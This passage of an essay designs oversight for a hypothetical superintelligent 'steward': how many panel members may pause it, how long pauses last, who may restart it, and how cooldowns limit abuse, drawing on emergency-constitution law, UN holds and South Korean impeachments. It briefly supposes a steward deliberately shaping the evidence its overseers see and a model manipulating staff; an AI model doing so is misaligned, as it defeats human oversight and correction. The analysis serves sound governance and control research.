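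Independent work doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify incidents of AI harm without seeing each other's answers. He then rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five. He deliberately chose harder cases, so five in 24 is not a general error rate, but the result shows that two separate judges can make the same mistake.

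Giving members different sources of evidence therefore seems more useful than adding members. Some could inspect hospitals and power stations in person, others could audit the steward's software, and others could track deaths, prices or crop yields from sources the steward does not run. Varied evidence is especially important because a steward might deliberately shape what the members see.

### Reaching members and corrupting them

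The calculations so far set no time limit, but in an emergency the panel may have to act quickly. Suppose each member has only a 50 percent chance of being able to answer within ten minutes, and therefore a 35 percent chance of signing in time. The panel then fails to halt a real danger within ten minutes 15 percent of the time if three signatures are required, 35 percent of the time if four are required, and over 99 percent of the time if nine are required.

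Enlarging the panel makes it easier to reach enough members. If it has 24 members and a pause still needs four signatures, the ten-minute failure rate falls from 35 percent to about 1 percent. But Sah and Stiglitz prove that a larger committee with an unchanged threshold always approves more proposals, including bad ones. Here the false alarm rate rises from 0.2 to 3 percent per review, which at the higher rate means about one false alarm every eight months. A duty rota that keeps most of the original twelve awake and within reach seems the better remedy, because it would avoid this increase.

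Bribery and threats can cause either kind of error, but the threshold determines which is easier to cause. If a pause needs three of twelve members, an attacker must control three to force one and ten to be sure of preventing one. If it needs nine, those numbers become nine and four. A low threshold therefore protects people from a steward's allies but exposes them to its enemies, such as a state planning an attack.

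An attacker doesn't need to bribe as many members as the threshold requires, because honest members sometimes vote to pause by mistake. If one of the twelve members always votes to pause, a threshold of three produces about five false alarms a year instead of one. If two do, it produces about 21. With a threshold of four, the rate is 0.8 a year with one corrupt member and 4.5 with two. Requiring a fourth vote therefore protects against corruption more than the simple table suggests, and a designer who fears bribery should probably prefer four to three.

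Public signatures would make some abuse easier to punish. Perez notes that it may be impossible to find out who pressed an escalator's stop button. Railways fine people who misuse passenger alarms, yet one operator recorded 219 deliberate activations in a year. Panel members would be few and known by name, so penalties should deter them better than they deter passengers. But penalizing every false alarm would also deter honest members, so penalties should apply only to bribery and bad faith.

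### Whether entitled people act

All the low missed-alarm rates depend on members voting to pause in 70 percent of real dangers. Nobody knows whether real people would do so that often. The nearest evidence comes from cases where someone was entitled to stop a machine or an AI system.

Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He started with 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, the two models recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had set beforehand, and decided the cases involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. For example, a security robot ran into a small child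 at a California shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the case among the roughly 80 percent in which nothing stopped the system.

In most of those cases, the means or authority to stop the system was missing, but in 340 of them somebody could have used an existing switch or legal power and did not. His totals imply that a stop was available in 580 of the 1,213 incidents and that someone used it in 238, or 41 percent. Companies, agencies, courts and service providers made most of the 241 stops, and technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32.

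The 41 percent probably understates how readily people act, because a stop that prevents harm is less likely to become a reported incident. It also measures whether anyone acted at all, rather than how often one person would vote to pause. Still, it is a reason to try a lower voting rate. If each member voted to pause in only 40 percent of real dangers, requiring three votes would miss 8 percent of them and requiring four would miss 23 percent.

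Stops occurred in 32 percent of incidents with more autonomous systems, compared with 18 percent with the least autonomous. This is mildly encouraging for a steward, although Perez warns that autonomy was among the harder things to classify.

A more worrying comparison comes from aviation, where airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned as it nears the runway. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots did so in only about 3 percent of such approaches, despite their training, clear authority and duty to act. Most of these approaches end in safe landings, so pilots may learn that they can ignore the rule. A panel that has seen several alarms come to nothing could also learn to ignore them.

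The passers-by in the Somerville escalator accident were untrained. One man pulled briefly at the victim's legs before leaving, and more than ten others passed afterwards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call*. Someone called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator a few minutes later. Some riders evidently saw that something was wrong but didn't think of the stop button, so indifference alone doesn't explain the delay.

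Bystanders responded better in two later entrapments. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes one that June in which passers-by pressed the stop button and the trapped person escaped unhurt. On 31 July, a woman's clothing caught in the same Somerville escalator that had trapped the man in February. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that a fellow rider pressed the button and that she suffered only a hand injury. According to Perez, the escalator stopped within about two minutes. The transit authority had by then run a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, though publicity about the death may have helped as much. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so the February case looks exceptional.

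### The andon cord

Some factories expect workers to raise an alarm many times a day. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a defect pulls the *andon* cord, which calls a team leader. The line keeps moving while the leader comes to help, and stops only if they haven't solved the problem before the car reaches a fixed point (Lean Blog, *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message*, 2026). During one plant visit, workers pulled cords almost constantly and leaders arrived within seconds, but the line stopped only once (Lean Blog, 2012). The plant had about one leader for every eight workers.

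Schifferes (2007), in the BBC report *The triumph of lean production*, wrote that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week, a difference that Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) attributes to fear and mistrust of managers. These counts are unreliable. *Lean Manufacturing*, on the blog of the training firm Gemba Academy, gives 5,000 pulls a *day* at Toyota's Kentucky plant, and IndustryWeek's *Toyota Alters Face Of Production* reports hundreds of actual stops per shift. Still, counting errors alone are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap between two car plants, which suggests that installing a cord is not enough to get people to pull it.

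There is less evidence about *stop-work authority*, the right of employees to halt or refuse dangerous work. The US Supreme Court has upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. Perez describes this right and California's refinery rules but gives no figures for how often workers use them.

Toyota's workers practise daily on small defects, but a panel might face only one real danger in a decade. Regular drills would help, and so would a quick response to every alarm. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

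The andon system also makes the first alarm easy to raise, because pulling the cord calls for help and doesn't commit anyone to a stop. A pause panel could likewise let any one member sound an alarm that obliges the other eleven to review the evidence and respond. It could also copy the fixed point, so that the steward halts after an hour unless ten members vote against halting. If everyone votes, this is the same as requiring three signatures for a halt. But if some members are asleep or afraid to commit themselves, their silence counts towards a halt instead of against it.

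That would guard against a timid panel, but it would also give an attacker a new way to force a pause. Someone who controlled one member and could keep two others from voting could halt the steward without persuading anyone. Reserve members could vote in place of those who don't answer, provided the attacker can't keep the reserves from voting too.

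## How long a pause lasts and who decides on restarting

A designer must also decide what happens after enough panel members have signed and the steward has stopped: how long the first halt lasts, who may extend it, what evidence an extension needs, and what happens by default if the deadline passes without a decision. That last rule probably matters most, because under some defaults a few panel members and a third of the assembly can keep the steward off permanently.

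### The first halt

The panel's halt has to last long enough for the assembly to meet and hear the evidence. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, applies the same test to a government's emergency powers after a terrorist attack. He would let a president or prime minister act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency then ends unless the legislature votes to continue it.

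The Roman Republic allowed much longer. When the Senate asked for a dictator, the consuls (the two chief magistrates) could appoint one for six months, with no renewal. They could not appoint themselves, which gave them a reason to resist the request. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed. But a Roman dictator might have needed that time to fight a war, while the panel only has to keep the pause in place until a larger body can decide.

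The designer of a steward also has to ask how long people can manage without it. If hospitals hold ten days' stock of medicines and nobody else can organize deliveries, a two-week full halt would kill patients before the assembly's deadline. The founders would need larger stocks or a rule that moves the steward into its reduced mode before the tenth day. A halt to new drug approvals alone does less harm each day and could safely last longer. A few days for a full halt and two weeks for a partial one seem reasonable starting points, but the right figures depend on the fallback services.

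### A rising majority

Under Ackerman's proposal, only the legislature can extend an emergency, and each stage needs a larger majority than the last. He calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". The table applies his percentages to an assembly of 600.

| Period | Agreement needed | Votes out of 600 | Smallest group that can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | The executive alone | none | none |
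| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 301 | 300 |
| Next two months | 60% | 360 | 241 |
| Next two months | 70% | 420 | 181 |
| Each further two months | 80% | 480 | 121 |

One of his reasons is that an emergency does more harm the longer it lasts. His emergency would let the police detain people without the usual evidence, and six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does. Frequent votes also force a public debate about whether the emergency is still necessary. Few modern legislatures can keep an 80 percent majority together for long, so under this rule the emergency will probably end. A government that will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use its powers gently, and it can't easily campaign as the country's only saviour.

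The rule also makes it easier for legislators to change their minds. Just after an attack, a doubtful legislator can vote for an emergency that would have passed anyway. A few months later, they can vote to end it without looking weak, because they have already supported it twice.

States of emergency can outlast their causes. In 1961 President de Gaulle declared one in response to an attempted military revolt in Algeria, and kept it in force for months after the revolt had failed. The French constitution let him decide both when to declare the emergency and when to end it. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, blames such persistence on constitutions that set out carefully how an emergency begins but neglect how it ends. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, France declared an emergency for 12 days, renewed it for about two years, and then made several of the powers permanent. Israel has had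 a state of emergency since 1948, and a simple majority of its parliament can renew it indefinitely. The last two are striking cases that Johnson selected, so we can't infer from them how often emergencies persist.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter in *State of Emergency: An Economic Analysis*, reports that about 90 percent of constitutions now provide for emergencies. In 1979, a little under 19 percent of the constitutions surveyed combined a time limit with a requirement that the legislature approve any extension. By 2017, the share had risen to 35.9 percent. Governments may not comply with these requirements. In comparisons across countries, governments also declared more emergencies where the constitution made it easier. A panel with a low threshold for pausing would probably use its power too, which makes the rules for ending a pause more important.

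South Africa has a short version of Ackerman's rule. A simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, but further extensions need 60 percent. When Ackerman wrote, one party had won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5 percent) at the previous election, so it could have renewed an emergency alone. Under the same rule, a party that wanted a steward gone and held 65 percent of the assembly could keep renewing a pause alone.

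Poland sets a fixed limit on states of emergency. The president can declare one for up to ninety days, and the lower house can extend it once, by sixty days. Ackerman objects that if the danger outlasts the limit, officials are tempted to break the law.

### Objections to the rising majority

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) reply in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that hundreds of days is not a short time. If an attack came every five years and each emergency lasted six months, a country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. The share would be larger for a steward. In the earlier model, a panel of twelve that needed three signatures would raise about one false alarm a year. If each halt lasted six months, the steward would be off about half the time.

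They also expect the public to lose interest after several false alarms, and politicians to find it hard not to declare an emergency after any fatal attack. A panel member who refused to sign after a fatal accident would face similar pressure.

Another objection, from Tribe and Gudridge, is that repeated deliberation and supermajority rules may strengthen two effects that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in group decisions. People hide their doubts when everyone around them seems to agree, and like-minded groups move towards more extreme versions of what they already believed. Support for an emergency could then grow from 60 to 80 percent because the doubters gave in, even though the danger had passed. Tribe and Gudridge concede that nobody can know in advance whether this will happen, and report that Ackerman thinks such findings apply better to juries than to legislatures. A secret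 ballot might reduce the pressure on an assembly's members, but it would also make them harder to hold to account.

Vermeule (2006) argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. Politicians who exploit panic, for instance, may have little reason to pass a law that prevents them from doing so. A steward's founders are in a better position, because they can write the rule before anyone holds the power it limits.

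### Adding power and taking it away

Ackerman's rule limits emergencies in which the government gains power. A pause takes power away from the steward, so the same rule may not fit.

A pause still benefits whoever takes over the steward's work. If the steward stops running the payment system, officials and engineers have to run it, and after six months they may not want to give it back. They might also be best placed to describe the steward as dangerous. Ackerman's worry about rulers who prolong an emergency therefore applies to this interim government, and so does most of his remedy. The harm from a pause may grow as stocks run out, each vote would remind people that the arrangement is temporary, and assembly members who supported the first halt would have a respectable way to oppose the third.

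Ending a pause too early carries a different risk from ending a terrorism emergency too early. When the emergency lapses, the police and courts still have their ordinary powers to deal with terrorists, but when a pause lapses, the steward regains its full authority, including whatever the panel was afraid of. At the 80 percent stage, 121 of 600 members could make the pause lapse. Ackerman can treat a return to normal as fairly safe, but restoring the steward's authority may be the danger. He expects 80 percent support to survive only if terrorists keep striking. Repeated disasters might unite an assembly in the same way, but a hidden defect that leaves the evidence disputed probably would not.

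Ackerman's highest stages also conflict with the vote on dissolution. If dissolution needs 400 votes and a late extension needs 480, an assembly with 420 members against the steward could dissolve it but could not pause it for another two months. Members who only wanted more time to investigate would then have a reason to vote for dissolution. It therefore makes sense to stop raising the threshold at two thirds. The panel could pause the steward for up to two weeks, a simple majority could extend the pause by two months, 60 percent could add another two months, and any further extension would need the same 400 votes as dissolution.

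That still lets a minority of 201 restart a steward that most people distrust. The alternative, letting a bare majority keep it off forever, would make the higher threshold for dissolution pointless. A designer can make the tradeoff less severe by making the restart partial, but can't fully avoid both risks.

### Evidence for an extension

An assembly can't judge a pause if the people who benefit from it control the information about it. Ackerman saw that his rule would make this worse, since a government that needs more votes for each extension has more reason to hide its mistakes. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The governing party would pick the chair from three names offered by the opposition. The committees would see every document immediately and report to the legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary. After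 the emergency, an inquiry under opposition control would publish a report within a year.

During a pause, the people outside the interim government are the equivalent of the opposition. An interim health ministry might want to conceal how many patients died because deliveries failed, and supporters of the steward would want to find out. But investigators who suspect the steward also need its records and software, so a committee of only its supporters would be a poor choice. It seems better for most members to come from outside the interim government, with seats reserved for people on both sides of the original vote.

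How much evidence the assembly needs depends partly on how the pause began. In the earlier model of a twelve-member panel, a pause with three signatures reflects a real danger only 9 percent of the time. With four signatures the figure is 46 percent, and with five it is 91 percent.

Suppose four members have signed, and an inquiry takes a week. If there is a fault, the inquiry finds it 80 percent of the time, and it never reports a fault that isn't there. If the inquiry finds nothing, the chance of a real danger falls from 46 to 15 percent:

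0.46 × 0.2 / (0.46 × 0.2 + 0.54) ≈ 0.15

If a halt does 10 units of harm and the danger would do 100, as assumed earlier, the chance that the danger is real is still above the 10 percent needed to justify another week's pause after a first inquiry finds nothing. After a second inquiry also finds nothing, the chance is 3 percent, and the steward should restart the superintelligence.

This assumes that the second inquiry can find things the first one missed. If it repeats the same tests, the chance stays at 15 percent, and the same reasoning would justify extending the pause indefinitely. So anyone who proposes an extension should have to name what investigators will check next and how long they need.

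Under this approach, the people who want to keep the steward off have to give reasons. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) instead puts the burden on the people who want to restart. It concerns a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task.

Any staff member who suspected an imminent and extreme risk could halt a model's training. One designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer halts would need more senior approval,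 and the board would make the final decision to extend the halt or resume training.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse such a low threshold, and relies on requiring senior approval after an hour to limit the damage. This safeguard also works well for a steward, because an hour-long false alarm is much easier to tolerate than a two-week one. A designer might therefore let two members order a very short halt and require four for a longer one.

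Before training resumed, the technical staff would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear regulators already expect something similar from reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to produce a watertight safety case for very advanced AI before such AI can be trained, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

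Applying the same standard to a steward that people already depend on could make its first pause permanent. If investigators couldn't prove beforehand that the steward was safe, a false alarm wouldn't help them prove it. The founders would be demanding complete evidence to restore power they had granted on incomplete evidence. A fairer test is whether investigators have explained and fixed the problem that caused the alarm, or have searched properly and found no problem.

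### When nobody decides

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board might decide lower-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and more consequential ones, such as resuming training after a pause, by supermajority. The proposal does not specify the size of the supermajority. It models the board on two American nuclear safety bodies with up to five members each. If four of five members had to agree, any two could keep the training halted.

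This default is sensible for a training run, where a mistaken restart might be irreversible and a long halt mainly delays benefits. For a steward, the same default lets a minority dissolve it. If restarting needs the votes of 400 of the 600 assembly members, three panel members can start a pause and 201 assembly members can make it permanent by voting against a restart, although dissolution is supposed to need 400 votes.

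| Rule when the panel's halt expires | Assembly members needed to keep the steward off |
|---|---|
| Stays off unless two thirds vote to restart | 201 |
| Stays off unless a simple majority votes to restart | 300 |
| Restarts unless a simple majority votes to extend | 301 |
| Restarts unless 60% vote to extend | 360 |
| Restarts unless two thirds vote to extend | 400 |

If the steward stays off until members vote to restart it, the founders would have to let just 201 members restart it to make a permanent pause as hard as dissolution. Restarting the steward by default unless 400 members vote to extend the pause would have almost the same effect, except that absent members would count towards restarting it rather than keeping it off.

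The default matters most if the assembly cannot meet, which might happen if a full halt stops trains and telephones or an enemy attacks during it. If the steward stays off by default, people could be left without medicine because 400 representatives couldn't reach a meeting. If it restarts by default, anyone who wants it back, including its human allies, can get their way by preventing the vote. Germany's constitution gives a joint committee of both houses the power to act when parliament cannot convene. An assembly could appoint a similar committee in advance, with reserve members in several places, and let it extend a pause for a week at a time until the full assembly can vote.

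Another option is for the steward to return in its reduced mode when the deadline passes. This reduces the harm from both mistakes, as long as the panel names any suspect functions when it orders the halt, so that they stay off while the rest come back.

### Suspending a president

The closest existing rule is probably Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1967. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job. With fifteen departments, that takes nine people. The vice president takes over immediately. If the president disputes the declaration, the same group has four days to repeat it. Congress must then assemble within 48 hours if it isn't already in session, and has 21 days to decide. The president takes the powers back unless two thirds of each house agree that the president is unable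 to serve.

So nine people can suspend a president, but if everyone votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives are enough to end the suspension. Continuing it against the president's will takes more votes than removing the president permanently, because impeachment also needs two thirds of the Senate but only a simple majority of the House. Impeachment does, however, require serious misconduct. The cabinet therefore can't use a temporary suspension as an easier way to remove a president. A steward's designer wants the same protection, and can get it by making the steward restart by default.

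The amendment has a vice president ready to take over the whole job at once, but a steward may have no comparable substitute. Congress's deadline applies only if the president objects, so a president in a coma can remain suspended without a vote. An obedient steward might not object either, so for a pause, the deadline should start running as soon as the panel signs.

Cabinet members also owe their jobs to the president, which makes them slow to act. The amendment allows Congress to choose another body to take the cabinet's place, so it leaves room for something like an independent panel. Nobody used Section 4 in its first fifty years. Its adoption shows that a country can accept such a rule, but gives no evidence of how the deadlines would work in a real dispute.

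### A staged return

The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 led to a real pause and restart, with hardly any of these rules in place. The letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get round the safeguards on Fable 5, the version open to the public. It replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Perez notes that the order is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had an end date.

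In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Perez describes this as a structured reopening that depended on evidence.

A steward could return in a similar way, first in its reduced mode, then with full powers in one region, and then everywhere. Investigators could check each stage before more people depended on the result. But each stage would need its own deadline and default. If moving from the reduced mode to full powers needed two thirds of the assembly, 201 members could confine the steward to routine work forever, which would amend its powers without the majority an amendment needs.

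The June restart also came with terms. Besides training the new safeguard, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared standard for judging how serious a bypass is. These commitments cover much more than one bypass of one model. Anthropic may have wanted some of them anyway, and it had said from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But Bove also points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

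Whoever controls a restart can ask for more than a repair. If three panel members could keep the steward off until it changed how it shared out water between two countries, they would be amending it without the assembly. The panel should be able to ask for an explanation and for proof that the fault is gone, but any lasting change to the steward's goals, powers or rules should still need the assembly's full majority. When the fault lies in the goals themselves, the repair is an amendment, so the assembly has to agree on new goals before the pause runs out or vote to extend it.

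## Stopping repeated pauses from becoming a veto

A deadline limits a single pause but doesn't stop the panel from ordering another. If four members can sign a new order the day after the steward restarts, they can keep it off indefinitely, so a third of a small panel could in effect dissolve it.

### How much of the time a steward could be off

Suppose each pause lasts *d* days and is followed by a cooldown of *c* days, during which the panel cannot order another. If the panel always orders a new pause as soon as it can, the steward is paused for *d*/(*d* + *c*) of the time.

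| Cooldown | 12-hour pauses | Three-day pauses | Two-week pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 6.7% | 30% | 67% |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 9% | 32% |
| 90 days | 0.6% | 3% | 13% |
| 365 days | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

To keep the steward running at least 95 percent of the time, the cooldown must be at least 19 times as long as the pause. That is nine and a half days for a 12-hour pause, but about nine months for a two-week one. Short pauses are therefore much easier to allow repeatedly.

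The rule also has to specify when the cooldown starts. With two-week pauses and a 30-day cooldown, the steward could be off 32 percent of the time if the cooldown starts when the pause ends, and 47 percent if it starts when the pause begins. A 14-day cooldown that starts with the pause gives no protection, because a new pause could begin as soon as the last one ended.

These percentages understate the harm to long tasks. If a batch of vaccine needs 60 uninterrupted days, a steward that is paused for two weeks after every 30 days of activity never finishes one, even though it is running two thirds of the time.

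A panel can also get its way by threatening a pause. Suppose a pause would do 10 units of harm, and four members threaten to order one unless the steward moves a factory to their region, which would do 3 units of harm. Giving in seems less harmful. A cooldown doesn't help much, because it starts only if the panel carries out its threat. Shorter pauses help because they reduce the harm the panel can threaten. A rule against the steward changing its plans in return for a promise not to pause it would also help.

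### Holds at the United Nations

A committee of the UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State, and every country must freeze the assets of those listed. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and a single objection defeats a proposal. A member that wants more time can instead place a "hold" on it.

Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), a member that places a hold on a proposal must give reasons and report on its progress after three months. Unless a resolution sets another deadline, the proposal can stay pending for six months, or up to nine in extraordinary circumstances if nobody objects to the extension. It then counts as approved unless a member formally objects. The deadline applies to the proposal rather than to each hold, so members can't prolong the delay by taking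 turns.

The time limit on holds did little to stop China from keeping Masood Azhar off the UN sanctions list, even though the hold looks like a well-designed temporary power. Azhar led Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistan-based armed group that was already listed. China placed a hold on India's proposal to list him on 31 March 2016, and Rediff (2016) reported that the other fourteen members supported the listing. China extended the hold that October and blocked the proposal in December, a day before the hold ran out, according to LSE's *Good terrorist, bad terrorist* (2017). The United States, Britain and France made a new proposal in January 2017. China put a hold on that too, extended it to 2 November, and again prevented the listing.

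After a bombing in Pulwama killed more than 40 Indian security personnel in February 2019, the same three countries tried again to have Azhar listed. China placed another hold on 13 March, an hour before the deadline. The Wire's *Once Again, China Blocks Terror Listing for Masood Azhar Listing in UN* (2019) counts this as the fourth hold since 2010. The committee listed Azhar on 1 May.

Holds were in force for roughly 20 of the 37 months between March 2016 and Azhar's listing. He stayed off the list for the other 17 months because China had objected outright. A time limit on a temporary power does little if its holder also has a permanent one. A pause panel shouldn't be able to get around its time limit this way, because it has no power to dissolve the steward.

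Chinese officials gave a different account. A spokesman told reporters that a hold was "completely different from a veto", according to The Express Tribune, and said China wanted time for a thorough assessment. *Listing of Maulana Masood Azhar* (2019), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, maintains that earlier proposals relied on factors outside the listing rules. China lifted its hold after the sponsors revised their application, which fits that explanation. But by Pakistan's own account, the revision removed a reference to the Pulwama attack, which is hard to describe as supplying missing evidence.

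China probably also won a concession from India. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *India's Completed Quest to Put Masood Azhar on the Global Terrorist List* (2019) reports that Chinese officials consulted Pakistan, their ally, before agreeing to the listing. India had apparently also become willing to tone down its criticism of China's Belt and Road building programme. A hold seems legitimate when a country wants more time on a disputed case, but not when it trades the hold for milder criticism of an unrelated programme. Outsiders can't be sure how much that trade mattered.

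The members who wanted the listing could appeal to the full Security Council, where a resolution needs nine votes. The Wire's *US Moves Draft Resolution in UNSC to Blacklist JeM Chief Masood Azhar* reports that the United States circulated a draft there in late March 2019. China could have vetoed it, but only in its own name and in front of the whole Council. China gave way five weeks later. Despite China's veto power, the draft may have helped by making the obstruction more embarrassing.

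### Suspended officials in South Korea

In South Korea, an official loses all powers as soon as the National Assembly votes for impeachment, and recovers them only if the Constitutional Court rejects the case. Impeaching a minister or prosecutor takes 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, and impeaching a president takes 200. Removing the official then takes at least six of the Court's nine justices. Suspension is therefore easier than removal, as in the two-threshold proposal, but no rule limits how many officials the Assembly can suspend.

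President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the Assembly from the time he took office in May 2022. During his presidency the Assembly impeached thirteen officials, and the Court removed only two of them, Yoon and the national police chief. The others got their powers back after months of suspension. The interior minister, whom the Assembly impeached over a crowd crush that killed 159 people in Seoul, was suspended for 167 days in 2023. The head of the broadcasting regulator was impeached after two days in office and suspended for 174 days from August 2024. Two earlier heads of the regulator had resigned before the Assembly could vote on impeaching them, because a suspension would have left the agency unable to work.

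A failed case isn't always frivolous, even though two removals out of thirteen looks like abuse. Opposition members said they were holding officials to account for deaths, political interference with broadcasters and misconduct by prosecutors. When the Court reinstated Prime Minister Han Duck-soo in March 2025, only one of eight justices voted for removal, but four found that Han had acted unconstitutionally by failing to appoint three judges, according to JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025). The several other cases that the Court rejected unanimously are better evidence of misuse.

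Han's case also shows how two thresholds can cause a dispute. Han was acting president when 192 members voted to impeach him, which was enough for a prime minister but not for a president. Two justices thought the higher threshold applied.

Yoon named the impeachments as one reason for declaring martial law in December 2024. The Court voted 8–0 to remove him, 111 days after the vote to impeach him (The Korea Times, 2025). The Court accepted that the opposition's conduct had raised concerns about impeachment as a tool of political pressure, but held that these concerns could not justify martial law. People who depend on the steward might retaliate against a panel that kept pausing it, even though an obedient steward wouldn't.

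Unlike a steward, a suspended minister or American president has a deputy who takes over at once. A steward's designer should therefore worry more about the length of each pause than South Korea's constitutional drafters did.

### Petitions of concern in Northern Ireland

The petition of concern is a good example of an exceptional safeguard that became routine, although it has no time limit and does not halt anything already running. Under the 1998 peace settlement, any 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly could sign a petition that raised the majority a measure needed and required substantial support from both unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The petition was meant to stop either community from outvoting the other on matters that might restart the conflict.

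Between 2011 and 2016 members submitted more than a hundred petitions, though there were fewer separate disputes because members sometimes petitioned against many amendments to one bill. The Democratic Unionist Party had 38 of the 108 seats, enough to submit a petition on its own. In November 2015 members voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the party blocked the motion with a petition, which its members saw as defending marriage as they understood it. The same year, Sinn Féin and the SDLP, the two main nationalist parties, used a petition against welfare cuts, which they said would hurt the poor. Both disagreements were serious, but neither was mainly about one community dominating the other.

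The parties agreed on a reform in January 2020, and the UK Parliament enacted it in 2022. The 30 signatures must now come from at least two parties, and members must wait 14 days before they can confirm the petition. They can no longer use a petition to protect a colleague from a vote on misconduct or to stop a bill at its first main debate.

It is hard to tell how much the reform achieved. The Assembly shrank to 90 seats in 2017, and no party has won 30 since, so single-party petitions had become impossible anyway. The Assembly also did not function for much of the following seven years. Still, the two-party requirement would suit a pause panel. If four governments each appointed three members, an order could require signatures from at least two governments' appointees. The 14-day wait would be unsuitable because an emergency might be over by then.

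### What a cooldown would block

A cooldown blocks honest members as well as dishonest ones. In the earlier model, a real danger arises about once in 520 weeks. If a two-week pause leads to a nine-month cooldown, a real danger has about a 7 percent chance of arising while the panel can do nothing. The true figure would probably be higher, because a defect that caused the first alarm could easily cause a second.

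Four members who want to protect a steward from interference could also use up the pause on purpose. They could order one over a trivial fault and accept a two-week interruption, which would make the steward immune from another pause for nine months. A single-use power, which the panel loses until the assembly restores it, has the same weakness, and the immunity could last longer if the assembly is slow or divided.

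South Korea's National Assembly first tried to impeach President Yoon on 7 December 2024, but the motion failed because most of his party stayed away and too few members voted. A second motion passed a week later. Korean law forbids the Assembly to reconsider a defeated motion in the same session, but the Constitutional Court accepted the second motion because it came in a new session. A strict one-year cooldown would have blocked that vote and protected a president whom all eight justices later voted to remove. One justice nevertheless suggested a law to limit how often members can bring the same impeachment again.

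### Making each repeat harder

A designer can require more agreement for a second pause instead of forbidding it. Ackerman proposed this for emergencies, because a government might try to avoid the higher stages of his rising majority rule by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another. He would require a new emergency to begin with the majority that the last one had reached. If a steward's last pause had reached the 60 percent stage, a new one would need 360 of the assembly's 600 votes from the start.

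That closes the loophole, but it also stops the panel from acting quickly just after a crisis. A less strict version would let the panel order a second pause of a few days with more signatures, and require the 360 votes to extend it. The extra requirement should also lapse after a year or two, because otherwise one long pause would make every later one harder.

The table compares several rules for the panel of twelve, using the error rates from the earlier model. The first pause needs four signatures, and each pause lasts two weeks.

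| Rule after the first pause | Most time that corrupt members can keep the steward off | Chance of missing a real danger soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.17% |
| Nine-month cooldown | 5% | 100% |
| Each member may sign only one order a year | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| Six signatures for another pause within a year | 3.8% with four or five corrupt members, 100% with six | 3.9% |
| Assembly majority for another pause within a year | 3.8% | Depends on how fast the assembly can meet |

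If each member can sign only one order a year, twelve members can form three groups of four and halt the steward for at most 42 days a year. But after four members sign an order in good faith, only eight can sign the next one. Reserve members could replace those four, although every four corrupt reserves could add another two weeks.

Requiring six signatures works well unless someone controls half the panel, so a designer could also give the assembly a role. The second pause in a year might need six signatures and last three days unless the assembly extended it, and a third would need the assembly's approval to begin. The panel alone could then keep the steward off for up to 17 days a year, or 4.7 percent of the time. This seems better than any single rule in the table, provided some part of the assembly can meet quickly.

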